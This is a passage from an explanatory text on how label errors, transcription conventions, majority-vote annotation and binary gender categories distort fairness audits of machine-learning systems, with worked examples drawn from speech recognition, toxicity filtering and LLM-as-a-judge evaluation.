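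Estimating δⱼ for one proxy also depends on the others being fair overall, since a bias shared by all of them would look like a real difference in health. The number of chronic conditions, the label Obermeyer and colleagues preferred to cost, also differed strongly by race in this analysis. The paper's text and table give opposite directions for these differences, so only their size is clear. The method is better at finding a proxy that is inconsistent with the others than at showing that any of them is right.

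### When a fairness constraint undoes label bias

Although wrong labels can make fairness criteria less reliable, a fairness criterion can sometimes correct for them. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain conditions, a developer who trains on biased labels and requires equal opportunity on those same labels gets the best possible system for the true labels. The developer doesn't need to know how many labels are wrong.

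Suppose a company wants to select qualified applicants, and a biased manager has labelled the training data. The best possible rule would select 200 people in group A and 100 in group B, and 80% of those selected in each group would really be qualified. The manager labelled group A correctly but marked 40% of the qualified people in group B as unqualified. Of the 100 people the rule would select in group B, 80 are qualified, but only 48 are labelled qualified.

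Without a fairness constraint, the company would reject all 100 people in group B, since rejecting them makes 48 apparent mistakes and selecting them makes 52. Under equal opportunity, it can reject everyone in group B only if it also rejects everyone in group A. That would make 160 + 48 = 208 apparent mistakes among these 300 people, while the best rule makes 40 + 52 = 92, so the company selects the right people in both groups.

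The result requires the following conditions:

1. The only label errors are qualified people in group B marked as unqualified. Each qualified person in group B has the same chance ν of this, whatever their other characteristics.
2. The best rule selects the same share of each group and has the same chance η of being wrong about every person. The groups are therefore equally qualified overall.
3. The developer has unlimited data, and group B's share of the population, r, satisfies this inequality:

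(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

The inequality ensures that group A is large enough to outweigh the errors in group B. If group B is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, the inequality holds for any ν below 1. The result can then hold even if the manager marks 99% of qualified people in group B as unqualified. Blum and Stangl also prove a version in which some members of group B are missing from the data.

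Equal opportunity works because the errors don't change the measured true positive rate, as when q is 1, but equalized odds fails because the same errors distort the measured false positive rate. Blum and Stangl also found demographic parity inadequate, though Sharma and Deshpande later identified conditions under which it works.

Sharma and Deshpande also proved that for equal opportunity the inequality is necessary as well as sufficient. Their proof shows how heavily the result depends on the second condition. In the example, everyone has either an 80% or a 20% chance of being qualified. Biased labels shift the company's cutoff, but any cutoff between 20% and 80% selects the same people. Real applicants also have chances in between, and a shifted cutoff can exclude them, as it did in the earlier example of a lender.

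For more realistic data, Sharma and Deshpande compare the trained system with one that can abstain on uncertain cases. If the abstaining system satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, and the same inequality holds, the two systems agree on all of those cases. They may disagree on the uncertain ones, where label bias may matter most. Sharma and Deshpande write that such simple models can't fully represent the historical and cultural biases in real data.

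Arrest data probably fail the first condition, since reoffenders in lightly policed neighbourhoods are more likely to escape arrest. The second condition is more plausible for some crimes. Blum and Stangl cite evidence that groups have very different arrest rates for alleged crimes they commit at similar rates.

Their theorem is a good reason to consider equal opportunity when a developer has independent evidence of this kind of bias. It doesn't help an auditor discover the bias, because the best rule would also satisfy equal opportunity if the labels were accurate. Other correction methods need equally specific assumptions. For example, the reweighting method in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* also assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion.

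### Experiments with known errors

Researchers can test fairness algorithms by starting with labels they trust and adding errors. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) did this empirically, building on Blum and Stangl's analysis, and reported "several critical limitations" of the algorithms. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compared label errors with another common problem, too few training records from the disadvantaged group. Label errors had a considerably larger effect on fairness, especially on the disadvantaged group's true positive rate.

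*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* studies software that outlines objects in pictures. The researchers introduced errors into a collection of face photographs by shrinking the recorded outlines for between a quarter and all of the women, and left the men's unchanged. The usual scores reduce the overlap between two outlines to a single number, which doesn't show where they differ or whether the recorded outline is too large or too small. The researchers therefore also measured the direction of suspected errors by subtracting the area that seemed to be missing from the area that seemed to be wrongly included. A negative result suggests that the recorded outlines are too small.

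Naturally occurring errors are harder to correct than simulated ones because nobody knows exactly what caused them. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) presents a method in which the developer specifies how the labels became biased. It tested the method on photographs of celebrities, with unreliable labels for whether the person's mouth was slightly open. Training on cleaned labels improved the F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, by 10.18%. The method achieved part of that gain without the cleaned labels by assuming that the errors depended on whether the person was smiling, had high cheekbones or appeared in a blurry photograph. Combining these assumptions worked better than using them separately, but the researchers needed the cleaned labels to measure how much of the gain was still missing.

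## Several legitimate labels: how speech should be transcribed

Methods for estimating or correcting label errors rely on each case having one right label, even if nobody recorded it. For example, a defendant either committed another crime or didn't. But a recording of speech may have several right transcripts. Auditors test a speech recognizer, software that turns speech into text, by comparing its output with a transcript written by a person. This transcript is the reference label, and what it contains depends on the labelling convention, the rules annotators follow to label each case.

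### Verbatim, non-verbatim and legal transcripts

A verbatim transcript contains everything the speaker said, including "um", repeated words and unfinished words. A non-verbatim transcript, also called clean or intended, leaves these out and may tidy the grammar. A legal transcript keeps distinctions that could matter as evidence, such as "I think" versus "I know", but can turn "I was go- going" into "I was going".

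Intended and verbatim transcripts suit different uses. Voice assistants need the intended command, according to *What Counts as an Error?* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for people who stutter. Surveys in *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (2026) found that people who stutter prefer intended transcripts for communication, while speech-language pathologists rely on verbatim ones in clinical work. Yet very few papers on recognizing atypical speech clearly state which kind they use as ground truth.

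Choi and colleagues count a convention as legitimate if it is recognized in professional practice, its choices serve an identifiable purpose, and nobody designed it to raise or lower a particular system's score. They call enforcing a single convention as ground truth "reference monism", and argue that it is an epistemic injustice to speakers whose speech the convention fits badly.

### How the convention changes the error rate

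The standard score for a recognizer is its word error rate (WER). The auditor finds the smallest number of word changes that separate the output from the reference, and divides it by the length of the reference:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra word. Suppose someone says, "Um, I I saw a re- red car." The verbatim reference has eight words, and the non-verbatim reference, "I saw a red car", has five.

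| Output | WER against the verbatim reference | WER against the non-verbatim reference |
|---|---|---|
| um I I saw a re- red cart | 1/8 = 12.5% | 4/5 = 80% |
| I saw a red cart | 4/8 = 50% | 1/5 = 20% |

Both systems misrecognized "car", which is an error under either convention. The other three errors occur only when a transcript in one style is scored against a reference in the other. With enough insertions, the word error rate can exceed 100%.

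In *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable*, Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) measured this effect on two widely used test sets. Their verbatim and intended references contained the same content words, but differed by a word error rate of 3.7% on TED-LIUM, a collection of talks, and 12.1% on AMI, a collection of meetings. On the talks, OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper had an error rate of 5.7% or 7.3% depending on the reference, although it missed the same 3.8% of content words either way.

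Wagner and colleagues attribute about 60% of Whisper's reported errors on the meetings to style. That may be somewhat too high, because they count every error except missing content words as style, which would include words the system made up.

### The experiment with AphasiaBank

These differences can affect a comparison between groups because some groups hesitate more often than others. People with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, often pause, repeat themselves and restart sentences. Those with fluent aphasia can produce sentences but use wrong words or sounds, while those with non-fluent aphasia struggle to produce words and speak in short sentences.

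Choi and colleagues used just under nine hours of interviews from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recorded speech. The speakers were 18 people with fluent aphasia, 12 with non-fluent aphasia and a control group of 29 without aphasia. Trained annotators from Rev, a transcription company, produced verbatim, non-verbatim and legal reference transcripts for each recording. The researchers tested seven system configurations. Five were versions of Rev's recognizer, which lets customers choose the style of the output. The other two were Whisper and CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper adapted to preserve hesitations.

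Rev's version 2 system in verbatim mode had an overall WER of 9.81% against the verbatim references and 17.38% against the non-verbatim ones. Insertions rose from 2.18% to 12.26% because the system kept hesitations that the non-verbatim references left out.

The change was larger for speakers with non-fluent aphasia. Their WER with this system rose from 17.53% to 30.44%, while the control group's rose from 4.03% to 8.76%. The gap between the groups grew from 13.50 to 21.68 percentage points. The researchers report this gap for all five Rev configurations.

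| Rev configuration | Gap, verbatim references | Gap, legal references | Gap, non-verbatim references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2, verbatim | 13.50 | 13.89 | 21.68 |
| Version 2, non-verbatim | 19.84 | 11.27 | 10.72 |
| Version 3, verbatim | 16.75 | 17.13 | 20.75 |
| Version 3, non-verbatim | 23.60 | 16.74 | 13.84 |
| Version 3, legal | 21.93 | 14.45 | 15.26 |

An auditor comparing the two version 2 systems would find the verbatim system fairer with verbatim references and less fair with non-verbatim ones. The smallest gap in the table is still 10.72 points, so all these systems work worse for speakers with non-fluent aphasia under every convention tested.

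### How much of the gap is a mismatch of styles

A critic could call the comparison unfair, since nobody should expect a recognizer in verbatim mode to produce clean text. If each version 2 system is scored only against its own style, the gaps are 13.50 and 10.72 points, which are fairly close. Most of the variation in the table comes from mismatched pairs.

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) supports this criticism. The audit tested six commercial services on a larger AphasiaBank sample of 321 speakers with aphasia and 216 control speakers. The researchers applied five levels of cleaning to both the references and the outputs, from none to the removal of all fillers, fragments and repetitions. The average WER for speakers with aphasia varied by no more than two points between levels. With the most thorough cleaning,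 it averaged 21% for non-fluent speakers and 7% for the control group, so a large gap remained even without a mismatch between references and outputs.

The level of cleaning could still change which service performed better. For speakers with aphasia, Whisper was significantly better than Amazon's service when cleaning was minimal and significantly worse when it was extensive.

Mismatches are also hard to avoid. Many recognizers offer no choice of style, and Choi and colleagues point out that major benchmarks use clean references, though this isn't stated. A mismatch in an audit can therefore look like poor recognition of a group's speech.

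The reversed ranking also depends on measuring the gap by subtraction. For the version 2 verbatim system, non-fluent speakers' WER was 4.3 times the control group's against verbatim references and 3.5 times against non-verbatim ones, so the ratio fell even though the gap in percentage points grew. The version 2 non-verbatim system had a ratio of 3.4 against verbatim references, so an auditor comparing ratios would have considered it the fairer system even with those references.

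Twelve people are also too few to represent non-fluent aphasia. In the larger audit, Mei and colleagues found an average WER of 21.5% for Broca's aphasia and 30.5% for global aphasia, both non-fluent types. A small group's average could therefore depend heavily on which types it includes. Choi and colleagues did not test whether their gaps were statistically robust and recommend that future work do so. Their results also come from a single collection of English interviews. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) warn that ignoring relevant variables in a dataset can lead to wrong conclusions about speaker groups, and recommend making the analysis as fine-grained as possible.

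The study also has close ties to Rev. One author did part of the work during an internship there, another works for the company, and Rev supplied the annotators and five of the seven configurations. Rev has a commercial interest in the subject. In *Reducing Evaluation Bias in Speech Recognition*, a company article about earlier research, del Rio (2024) wrote that "the real accuracy rates could be better than we thought". These ties don't undermine the basic finding, which follows from how WER works, but someone outside the company should check the size of the effect.

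### Adapting equalized odds to transcripts

Equalized odds compares people who have the same label. That works when the label is "repaid" or "defaulted", but hardly any two speakers in a test set will have the same transcript. Also, WER is a continuous score, so there are no true and false positives to count. An auditor has to adapt the criterion before saying that a recognizer satisfies or violates it.

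The simplest substitute is to require the same average error in each group, where E stands for the average:

E(WER | G = 1) = E(WER | G = 2)

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* suggests two other adaptations. One uses a threshold, so that a transcript counts as acceptable if its WER is, for example, at most 20%:

P(WER ≤ 20% | G = 1) = P(WER ≤ 20% | G = 2)

An auditor could also apply the criterion to individual words by comparing the share of reference words that the system recognized in each group. This share resembles a true positive rate. A false positive rate is harder to define because there is no list of all the words a speaker didn't say.

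Each version still depends on the reference transcript. Suppose a recognizer gets every intended word right and drops every hesitation and repetition. Its WER against non-verbatim references is 0% for everyone, so it satisfies every version. If hesitations and repetitions make up 5% of the control group's words and 25% of the words of speakers with aphasia, its WERs against verbatim references are 5% and 25%. The recognizer would be useless to a speech pathologist who wanted to track those hesitations, and an audit with non-verbatim references would not reveal this.

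Choi and colleagues write that a system could satisfy equalized odds against a clean reference and still burden some speakers more than others. The invented recognizer shows that this is possible under the adapted criteria. Their experiment shows that the choice of reference changes the size of a disparity, but it doesn't provide a real example of such a system, because every system it tested has a gap in WER.

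### Earlier studies with several references

Other researchers had already compared references, but not groups of speakers. In *Multi-Reference Evaluation for Dialectal Speech Recognition System*, Ali, Magdy and Renals asked five people to transcribe each segment of Egyptian Arabic, which has no standard spelling, and scored recognizers against all five versions together.

McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts*, used a similar method for English. They obtained verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts of 16 hours of podcasts and 10 hours of company earnings calls. Where the two transcripts differed, they accepted output that matched either. They also calculated the error rate on only the parts where the two agreed.

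| Recognizer | Verbatim reference | Non-verbatim reference | Either reference | Parts where both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13.11% | 6.41% | 4.50% | 3.83% |
| Rev, verbatim | 7.74% | 14.57% | 6.35% | 5.86% |
| Rev, non-verbatim | 14.06% | 5.37% | 5.29% | 4.62% |

One of Rev's systems performs best against either reference transcript alone, but OpenAI's system performs best when style no longer matters. All the researchers worked for Rev, so OpenAI's win is more convincing than a result that favoured their employer.

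Simple cleaning rules, which removed fillers, stutters and repetitions and standardized spelling, reduced OpenAI's WER on the podcasts from 11.21% to 9.23%, while allowing either reference reduced it to 5.45%. The 5.45% figure is partly a result of leniency, because a system scored against the closer of two references will nearly always do better. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that allowing either reference can also hide transcribers' mistakes.

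Transcription conventions can affect more than hesitations. In *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts*, Heuser, Kendall and colleagues (2024) collected four human transcripts of about 10 hours of African American English. Linguists had produced one, and the researchers ordered the other three from transcription companies, requesting verbatim text. Scored against each other, the human transcripts had word error rates of about 10% to 20%. A recognizer's error rate could shift by about five points depending on which transcript served as the reference.

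Some of the differences were in grammar. In African American English, "she be working" means that she works regularly, so a transcriber who writes "she is working" changes the meaning. Rev's style guide told transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", which Heuser and colleagues consider ambiguous for varieties other than standard English. A company may follow a recognized convention for a plausible purpose, such as readability, and still misrepresent what people said. Choi and colleagues partly accept this point. They note that an institution's convention can be dominant without being authoritative for the speakers it describes.

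However, they also cite the study as showing that transcription style drives measured disparities for speakers of African American English. The study included no other group for comparison, so it could not show this. The differences were also not all stylistic. The three kinds of style difference the researchers tested for accounted for just under 30% of the total, and the rest may include mishearings and typing errors.

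### Careless transcripts in an Indian audit

Sometimes a gap between groups comes from plain mistakes in the labels. For *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) recorded 112 high school and college students from rural and urban India, who all spoke English as a second language. They hired freelance transcribers and used the transcripts to test speech recognizers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The recognizers appeared to do much worse for rural students.

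The rural students made more grammatical errors in English. The transcribers, who lived in cities, corrected these errors against their instructions. The recognizers transcribed what the students had said, and the audit counted the differences as the recognizers' mistakes. The research team restored the original wording, then added missing filler words and half-finished words. The measured error rates for rural students fell, and the gap disappeared.

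The transcribers had broken the audit's rules, and a second person could find such errors by checking the transcripts against the recordings and instructions. The annotators in the AphasiaBank experiment worked under three different sets of rules. Listening to the recordings again could reveal mistakes in their transcripts, but it wouldn't show that the verbatim version was right and the non-verbatim version wrong.

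The cases are similar, though, in that the cleaning in India also moved the transcripts towards the verbatim convention. If the audit's standard had been polished English, the transcribers' corrections would have been right, and the recognizers' faithful output would have counted as errors. The rural-urban gap was spurious only because the audit was meant to test whether the recognizers captured what students said. Mishra and Gorana show the gap in a chart without giving figures, and their own team did the cleaning, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

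### Whether the purpose settles the convention

Choi and colleagues say that none of their three conventions is objectively correct. But some transcripts are wrong under any convention, such as one that has "cart" where the speaker said "car". Choi and colleagues also cite a study in which eight trained forensic transcribers produced substantially different transcripts of the same recording, and they regard the differences as legitimate interpretations. But if two transcribers hear different words in unclear audio, at least one of them is probably wrong about what the speaker said.

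A stronger objection is that a convention can be correct for a particular purpose. A survey by Mei and colleagues gives this some support. They showed six people with aphasia several versions of a sentence from the recordings. All six preferred the most heavily cleaned version, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", and they strongly agreed that it came closest to what the speaker intended.

This complicates the claim that clean references disadvantage people with aphasia. If these six people used a recognizer to write messages, they would want it to leave out their hesitations. A system that kept every "um" would fail to do what they wanted, and its poor score against a clean reference would reflect that failure. Choi and colleagues can reply that they are discussing how to evaluate systems, not what text users should receive, but the two questions are not entirely separate, because an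 evaluation for a particular use should measure whether the system does what its users need.

Six people can't represent everyone with aphasia, and they did not all want the same thing in every situation. Some who were earlier in their recovery were interested in less heavily cleaned transcripts as a record of their progress. Participants also wanted a choice of styles. Mei and colleagues add that doctors diagnosing aphasia may need verbatim transcripts, because repeated words and phrases help them monitor the condition.

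When a speech recognizer has one main use and the people affected agree on what they need, its purpose determines how the reference transcript should be written. A public benchmark has no single purpose of this kind, because it ranks recognizers for customers with many different uses. People may even need different transcripts of the same recording. After a medical appointment, a patient may want a readable record of what they said, while their speech pathologist wants every hesitation. Someone then has to decide whose needs the reference will reflect, and *What Counts as an Error?* argues that choosing a reference without disclosing the choice "hard-codes a normative decision".

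Developers can avoid part of the conflict by letting users choose between verbatim and intended transcripts. Wagner and colleagues trained versions of Whisper on mixtures of the two. Without a signal for style, the models unpredictably kept some hesitations and dropped others over a wide range of mixtures. With a tag for each style, users could request either one, and auditors could compare the output with a reference in the same style. But a service that offers both still needs a default, and Mei and colleagues note that the default may determine what most users get.

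## Judgments and people that the label leaves out

When two transcripts of a recording are both legitimate, an auditor can obtain both and compare the results. But for many other tasks, developers collect several judgments of each case and keep only one. A company training a toxic-comment filter, for instance, may ask five people about each comment and record only the most common answer. Anyone who sees only that label can't tell whether the annotators disagreed. A label can also leave out people when none of its allowed values is true of them. In both cases, the information is lost before an auditor calculates any error rate.

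### How a vote hides a minority's judgment

Suppose four of the company's five annotators belong to group A and one belongs to group B. They label 100 comments about each group. The annotator from group B consistently finds a certain remark about group B demeaning, while the other four consider it harmless. The company then trains a filter that matches the majority's labels perfectly.

| Comments | Annotators who say "toxic" | Recorded label | Filter |
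|---|---|---|---|
| About A: 20 openly abusive | 5 of 5 | Toxic | Removes |
| About A: 80 others | 0 of 5 | Not toxic | Keeps |
| About B: 20 openly abusive | 5 of 5 | Toxic | Removes |
| About B: 20 with the demeaning remark | 1 of 5 | Not toxic | Keeps |
| About B: 60 others | 0 of 5 | Not toxic | Keeps |

The filter removes 20% of the comments about each group. Its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% for both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. But the annotator from group B considers 40 of the comments about group B toxic, and the filter removes only half of those. An auditor who has only the recorded labels can't calculate that figure.

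Assigning more annotators to each comment makes the problem worse. If a fifth of a large pool belongs to group B and the company picks five people at random for each comment, group B will have a majority on about 6% of comments. With 25 people per comment, it will have a majority on about 0.04%.

The 6% also causes a problem, because the same remark is then labelled toxic in a few comments and harmless in the rest. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, point out that voting can turn consistent individual judgments into inconsistent labels. A developer could easily mistake this inconsistency for random noise. They also note that the people who know most about a comment may be rare among annotators. In one study they cite, annotators from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently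 from graduate students. Few such people work on general crowdsourcing platforms, so they would usually be outvoted.

People often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) uses a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from a pool of 17,280 on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time about whether it was toxic at all. The paper also cites a toxicity classifier with a ROC AUC (the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one) of 0.95. This fell to 0.73 once researchers properly accounted for labels from people outside the majority.

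### Predicting each annotator separately

Developers can keep the individual labels and delay the vote until after the model makes its predictions. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model with a shared network that processes the text and a separate output for each annotator. Each output learns from the posts its annotator labelled and predicts how that annotator would label a new post.

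They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, at least three per post. A vote among the model's 18 predictions matched the annotators' majority label with an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on the majority labels. Training 18 separate models gave only 53.5, presumably because some annotators had labelled too few posts. For recognizing six emotions in Reddit posts, the new model did better on two and worse on four, mostly by margins too small to mean much.

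The F1 scores measure how well the model predicts the majority, so they are not evidence that it protects a minority. For the demeaning remark, it would ideally predict four votes of "not toxic" and one of "toxic". The final label would still be "not toxic", but the company could see the split. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measure the split by multiplying the predicted share of "toxic" votes by the share of "not toxic" votes. For the remark this is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, on a scale from 0 for a unanimous vote to 0.25 for an even split. On the Gab data, the average was 0.170 where the model got the majority label wrong and 0.049 where it got it right, so a company could send the divisive posts to a human moderator. But the number doesn't show who disagrees. It would also be 0.16 if one careless person from group A had cast the only "toxic" vote.

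*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree with each other and models each cluster instead of each person. Across several datasets, this predicted labels better than majority voting. It also predicted them better than using one model per annotator, and with less computation. The number of clusters matters because a small group with a distinctive view could end up inside a larger cluster.

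### Choosing whose judgment counts

Gordon and colleagues argue that any toxicity classifier has to side with some people against others, and that its developers should make this choice openly. In jury learning, their method, a developer specifies characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation for the 12 seats on a jury. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate a comment and averages their ratings. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median result.

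In the earlier example, suppose annotators from group B would rate the demeaning remark 3, everyone else would rate it 0.5, and an average of 1 or more counts as toxic. A jury with two members from group B gives an average of 0.92 and a jury with three gives 1.13, so replacing one juror can change the verdict. The system can search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse the verdict, which lets a company see how much the verdict depends on its choice of jury.

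To find out what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, and analyzed the juries of 16. Thirteen of the 16 said they aimed for diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. On average, the share of non-White members in their juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, 74% of whom were White. The juries' verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier on 13.6% of comments. Two annotators disagreed on 46.4% of the comments whose classification changed, compared with 37.2% of the rest.

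The whole 14% cannot be attributed to the choice of jurors, because the two systems differed in design as well as in whose views they represented. The standard classifier was trained on combined labels, without regard to who had given them. Design matters even when the people are the same. On comments with ten annotators, jury learning predicted the average rating with a typical error of 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. To isolate the effect of jury composition, researchers could use the same model to compare the moderators' juries with juries that match the original annotators.

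There is better evidence that the standard classifier represents some people less well than others. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. With jury learning, the errors were 0.65 and 0.62. These errors are measured against each person's own ratings, so they reveal a difference that combined labels would have hidden.

Knowing an annotator's demographic groups helps predict their judgments, but knowing the individual helps more. The standard classifier's average error across all annotators was 0.90. A version of jury learning given each person's demographic groups but not their identity reduced the error to 0.81, and the full version reduced it to 0.61. A company that recorded only how "women" or "Black annotators" voted would miss much of the disagreement within those groups.

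Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could choose a jury of racists, which would produce a racist classifier, and that companies might use juries to avoid responsibility for their decisions. They recommend publishing the composition of each jury so that people can object to it. Detailed information about annotators also creates a privacy risk, especially for people with rare combinations of characteristics.

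### Mistakes and real disagreements

Annotators sometimes misread a comment or click the wrong button, and majority voting is a sensible way to remove these errors. So a defender of voting could say that the lone vote from group B was probably a mistake.

The company could check for carelessness by hiring a second annotator from group B. Of the 100 comments about the group, 80 seem harmless to all the annotators from group A. If the two annotators from group B each marked 20 of these 80 as toxic at random, they would both mark about five of the same comments. If they mark the same 20, carelessness is not a plausible explanation. The company could also show the first annotator the same comments a month later and see whether the answers change. Neither test is possible once the company has combined the votes and deleted the originals.

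Annotators can be consistently wrong. The transcribers in Mishra and Gorana's Indian audit consistently corrected rural students' grammar, against instructions. Similarly, annotators who don't know a dialect may keep mistaking its ordinary expressions for abuse. They would agree with each other and could easily be the majority. To tell a misunderstanding from a difference in values, the company would have to ask annotators for their reasons. If a question has a factual answer, such as whether a summary contradicts its source, the company could settle it by checking the source.

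In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) criticize the habit of treating annotators as faulty instruments that measure a single truth. They searched 30,897 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025 and analyzed 346 about how people produce labels. They found that annotators with insecure jobs may give the answer they think the client wants, because a label that differs from the others can cost them pay. High agreement may therefore partly reflect how the company pays its workers.

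The review identifies themes in the literature but doesn't measure how often these problems occur. Its three reviewers screened 3,043 papers by title and abstract, and a paper advanced if at least two agreed to include it. People keep using votes because they are a reasonable way to make that many decisions. A vote does more harm when it becomes the only record of what people thought about a contested question.

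### Ratings for language models

Developers face the same problem when they evaluate language models. Human ratings are expensive, so developers often have a second language model judge whether the first model's answers are helpful, relevant or toxic. To check this judge, they compare its ratings with human ratings, which they usually combine into one "gold" label per answer. In the toxicity example, a judge that called all 20 demeaning remarks harmless would agree with the gold labels every time.

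Information can also disappear before any vote, when a rater considers more than one rating reasonable but has to pick one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare this "forced choice" with a "response set", in which raters select every option they consider reasonable.

Suppose 100 people must say whether an answer is toxic, and 30 say yes and 70 say no. Let β be the share of those who said no but would also have accepted yes. Then:

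share who consider "toxic" reasonable = 0.30 + β × 0.70

The share is 30% if β is 0 and 51% if β is 0.3. A company that blocks any answer that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic would allow this one in the first case and block it in the second, even though the recorded votes are the same.

A judge model may also choose differently from people when it has to pick one of two reasonable options. The usual agreement score counts this as an error, even if the judge and the people would select the same response set. A judge can also give the same forced answers as people but would select different response sets. In both cases, a developer who relies on the score may pick the wrong judge.

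Guerdan and colleagues tested this with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models acting as judges. For each of several measures of agreement with human ratings, they selected the judge that scored best, then checked how well it performed in practice, for instance in deciding which answers to block. Judges selected by standard forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

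That figure is a worst case, and it depends on simulated human ratings. An earlier draft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, explains that the existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers tried a range of values for people's β, based on the values they had measured for the models. The models' β varied widely, from 0.10 to 0.53 when they rated the fluency of summaries. For that task, one standard measure picked GPT-3.5 Turbo as the best judge, although its error in estimating how many summaries were fluent was 28 percentage points larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. On another task, a standard measure did pick the best judge, and the best of the forced-choice measures worked almost as well as response sets until people's β reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

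Both of those models are long out of date, but a better judge still can't recover opinions that the human ratings never recorded. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or letting raters select several options. If a developer already has a large set of forced-choice ratings, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items gives most of the benefit.

Munir and colleagues describe a related problem with the human ratings. Annotators increasingly check a model's suggested labels instead of writing their own, and they are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the work of disagreeing with it. If a developer then uses the confirmed labels to validate a similar model, part of that model's agreement with the labels comes from the first model's suggestions.

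### When no available label is right

Software that estimates gender from a photograph usually has only two possible outputs, and for some people neither is correct. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined 58 papers on this technology from leading pattern recognition publications. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, more than 90% of the papers treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable. Of the papers specifically about gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical.

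These assumptions lead to different errors. An annotator who relies on physical features may label a trans man as a woman, although the correct value was available. A non-binary person, whose gender is neither man nor woman, gets a wrong label whichever value the annotator chooses.

In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) studied ten commercial services. Eight classified gender, and all eight used two values, such as "male" and "female". One of them, Kairos, returned a probability for each value, and the two always added up to 1, so no result could mean that neither applied. The researchers then tested services from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used to describe their gender.

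The services did consistently worse on transgender people. CU Boulder's *Facial recognition software has a gender problem* (2019) reports that they were wrong about trans people more than a third of the time, but very accurate for many other men and women. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Facial recognition technology struggles to see past gender binary* puts the error rate for trans men at 38%. No service could give a correct answer for the 1,050 photographs tagged nonbinary, genderqueer or agender.

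Hashtags are an imperfect reference label because many people used several, and people who publicly tag their gender may not be typical. But hashtags let the researchers compare the software's output with how people described themselves, which an audit using the services' own two categories could not have done.

Suppose a test set contains 980 men, 980 women and 40 non-binary people. Annotators have to label everyone as a man or a woman, and they assign 20 of the non-binary people to each category. A classifier matches 95% of the labels.

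| People | Number | Matches the recorded label | Matches the person's own description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 980 | 931 (95%) | 931 (95%) |
| Women | 980 | 931 (95%) | 931 (95%) |
| Non-binary people | 40 | 38 (95%) | 0 (0%) |

The audit file has only two groups, each of 1,000 people, and the classifier is right about 950 in each. Its accuracy is equal across the groups, but it is wrong about all 40 non-binary people. Better training wouldn't help, because a classifier that matched every recorded label would still be wrong about them.

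An auditor who asked for the true positive rate for non-binary people would need to calculate

P(Ŷ = non-binary | Y = non-binary)

Nobody in the file has that label, so the rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. An undefined rate is easier to overlook than a rate of 0% because an audit report would have no row for it.

Comparing accuracy is still useful for people the categories cover. Scheuerman and colleagues cite an audit in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers on 1,270 faces. That audit also used only two genders, but it found a serious disparity between the groups it recorded, with the classifiers misclassifying darker-skinned women most often.

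### Adding a column or a category

When the problem is a missing group, recording that group solves it for many systems. Suppose a lender approves 90% of creditworthy men and women but rejects every non-binary applicant. Its records list 1,000 creditworthy people as men and 1,000 as women, but 20 in each group are non-binary. The true positive rate is then 88.2% in both recorded groups, so there is no gap. If the lender let applicants describe their own gender, an auditor would see rates of 90% for men, 90% for women and 0% for non-binary applicants. Recording gender works here because the label, whether someone repays a loan, applies to non-binary people as well as to anyone else.

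The same change does not expose the gender classifier's failure. If the auditor adds a column with people's own descriptions but keeps the old labels, the accuracy for non-binary people is 95%, as the table shows. To expose the failure, the auditor also has to replace the labels. Even then, with only 40 people, it would be hard to measure any later improvement precisely.

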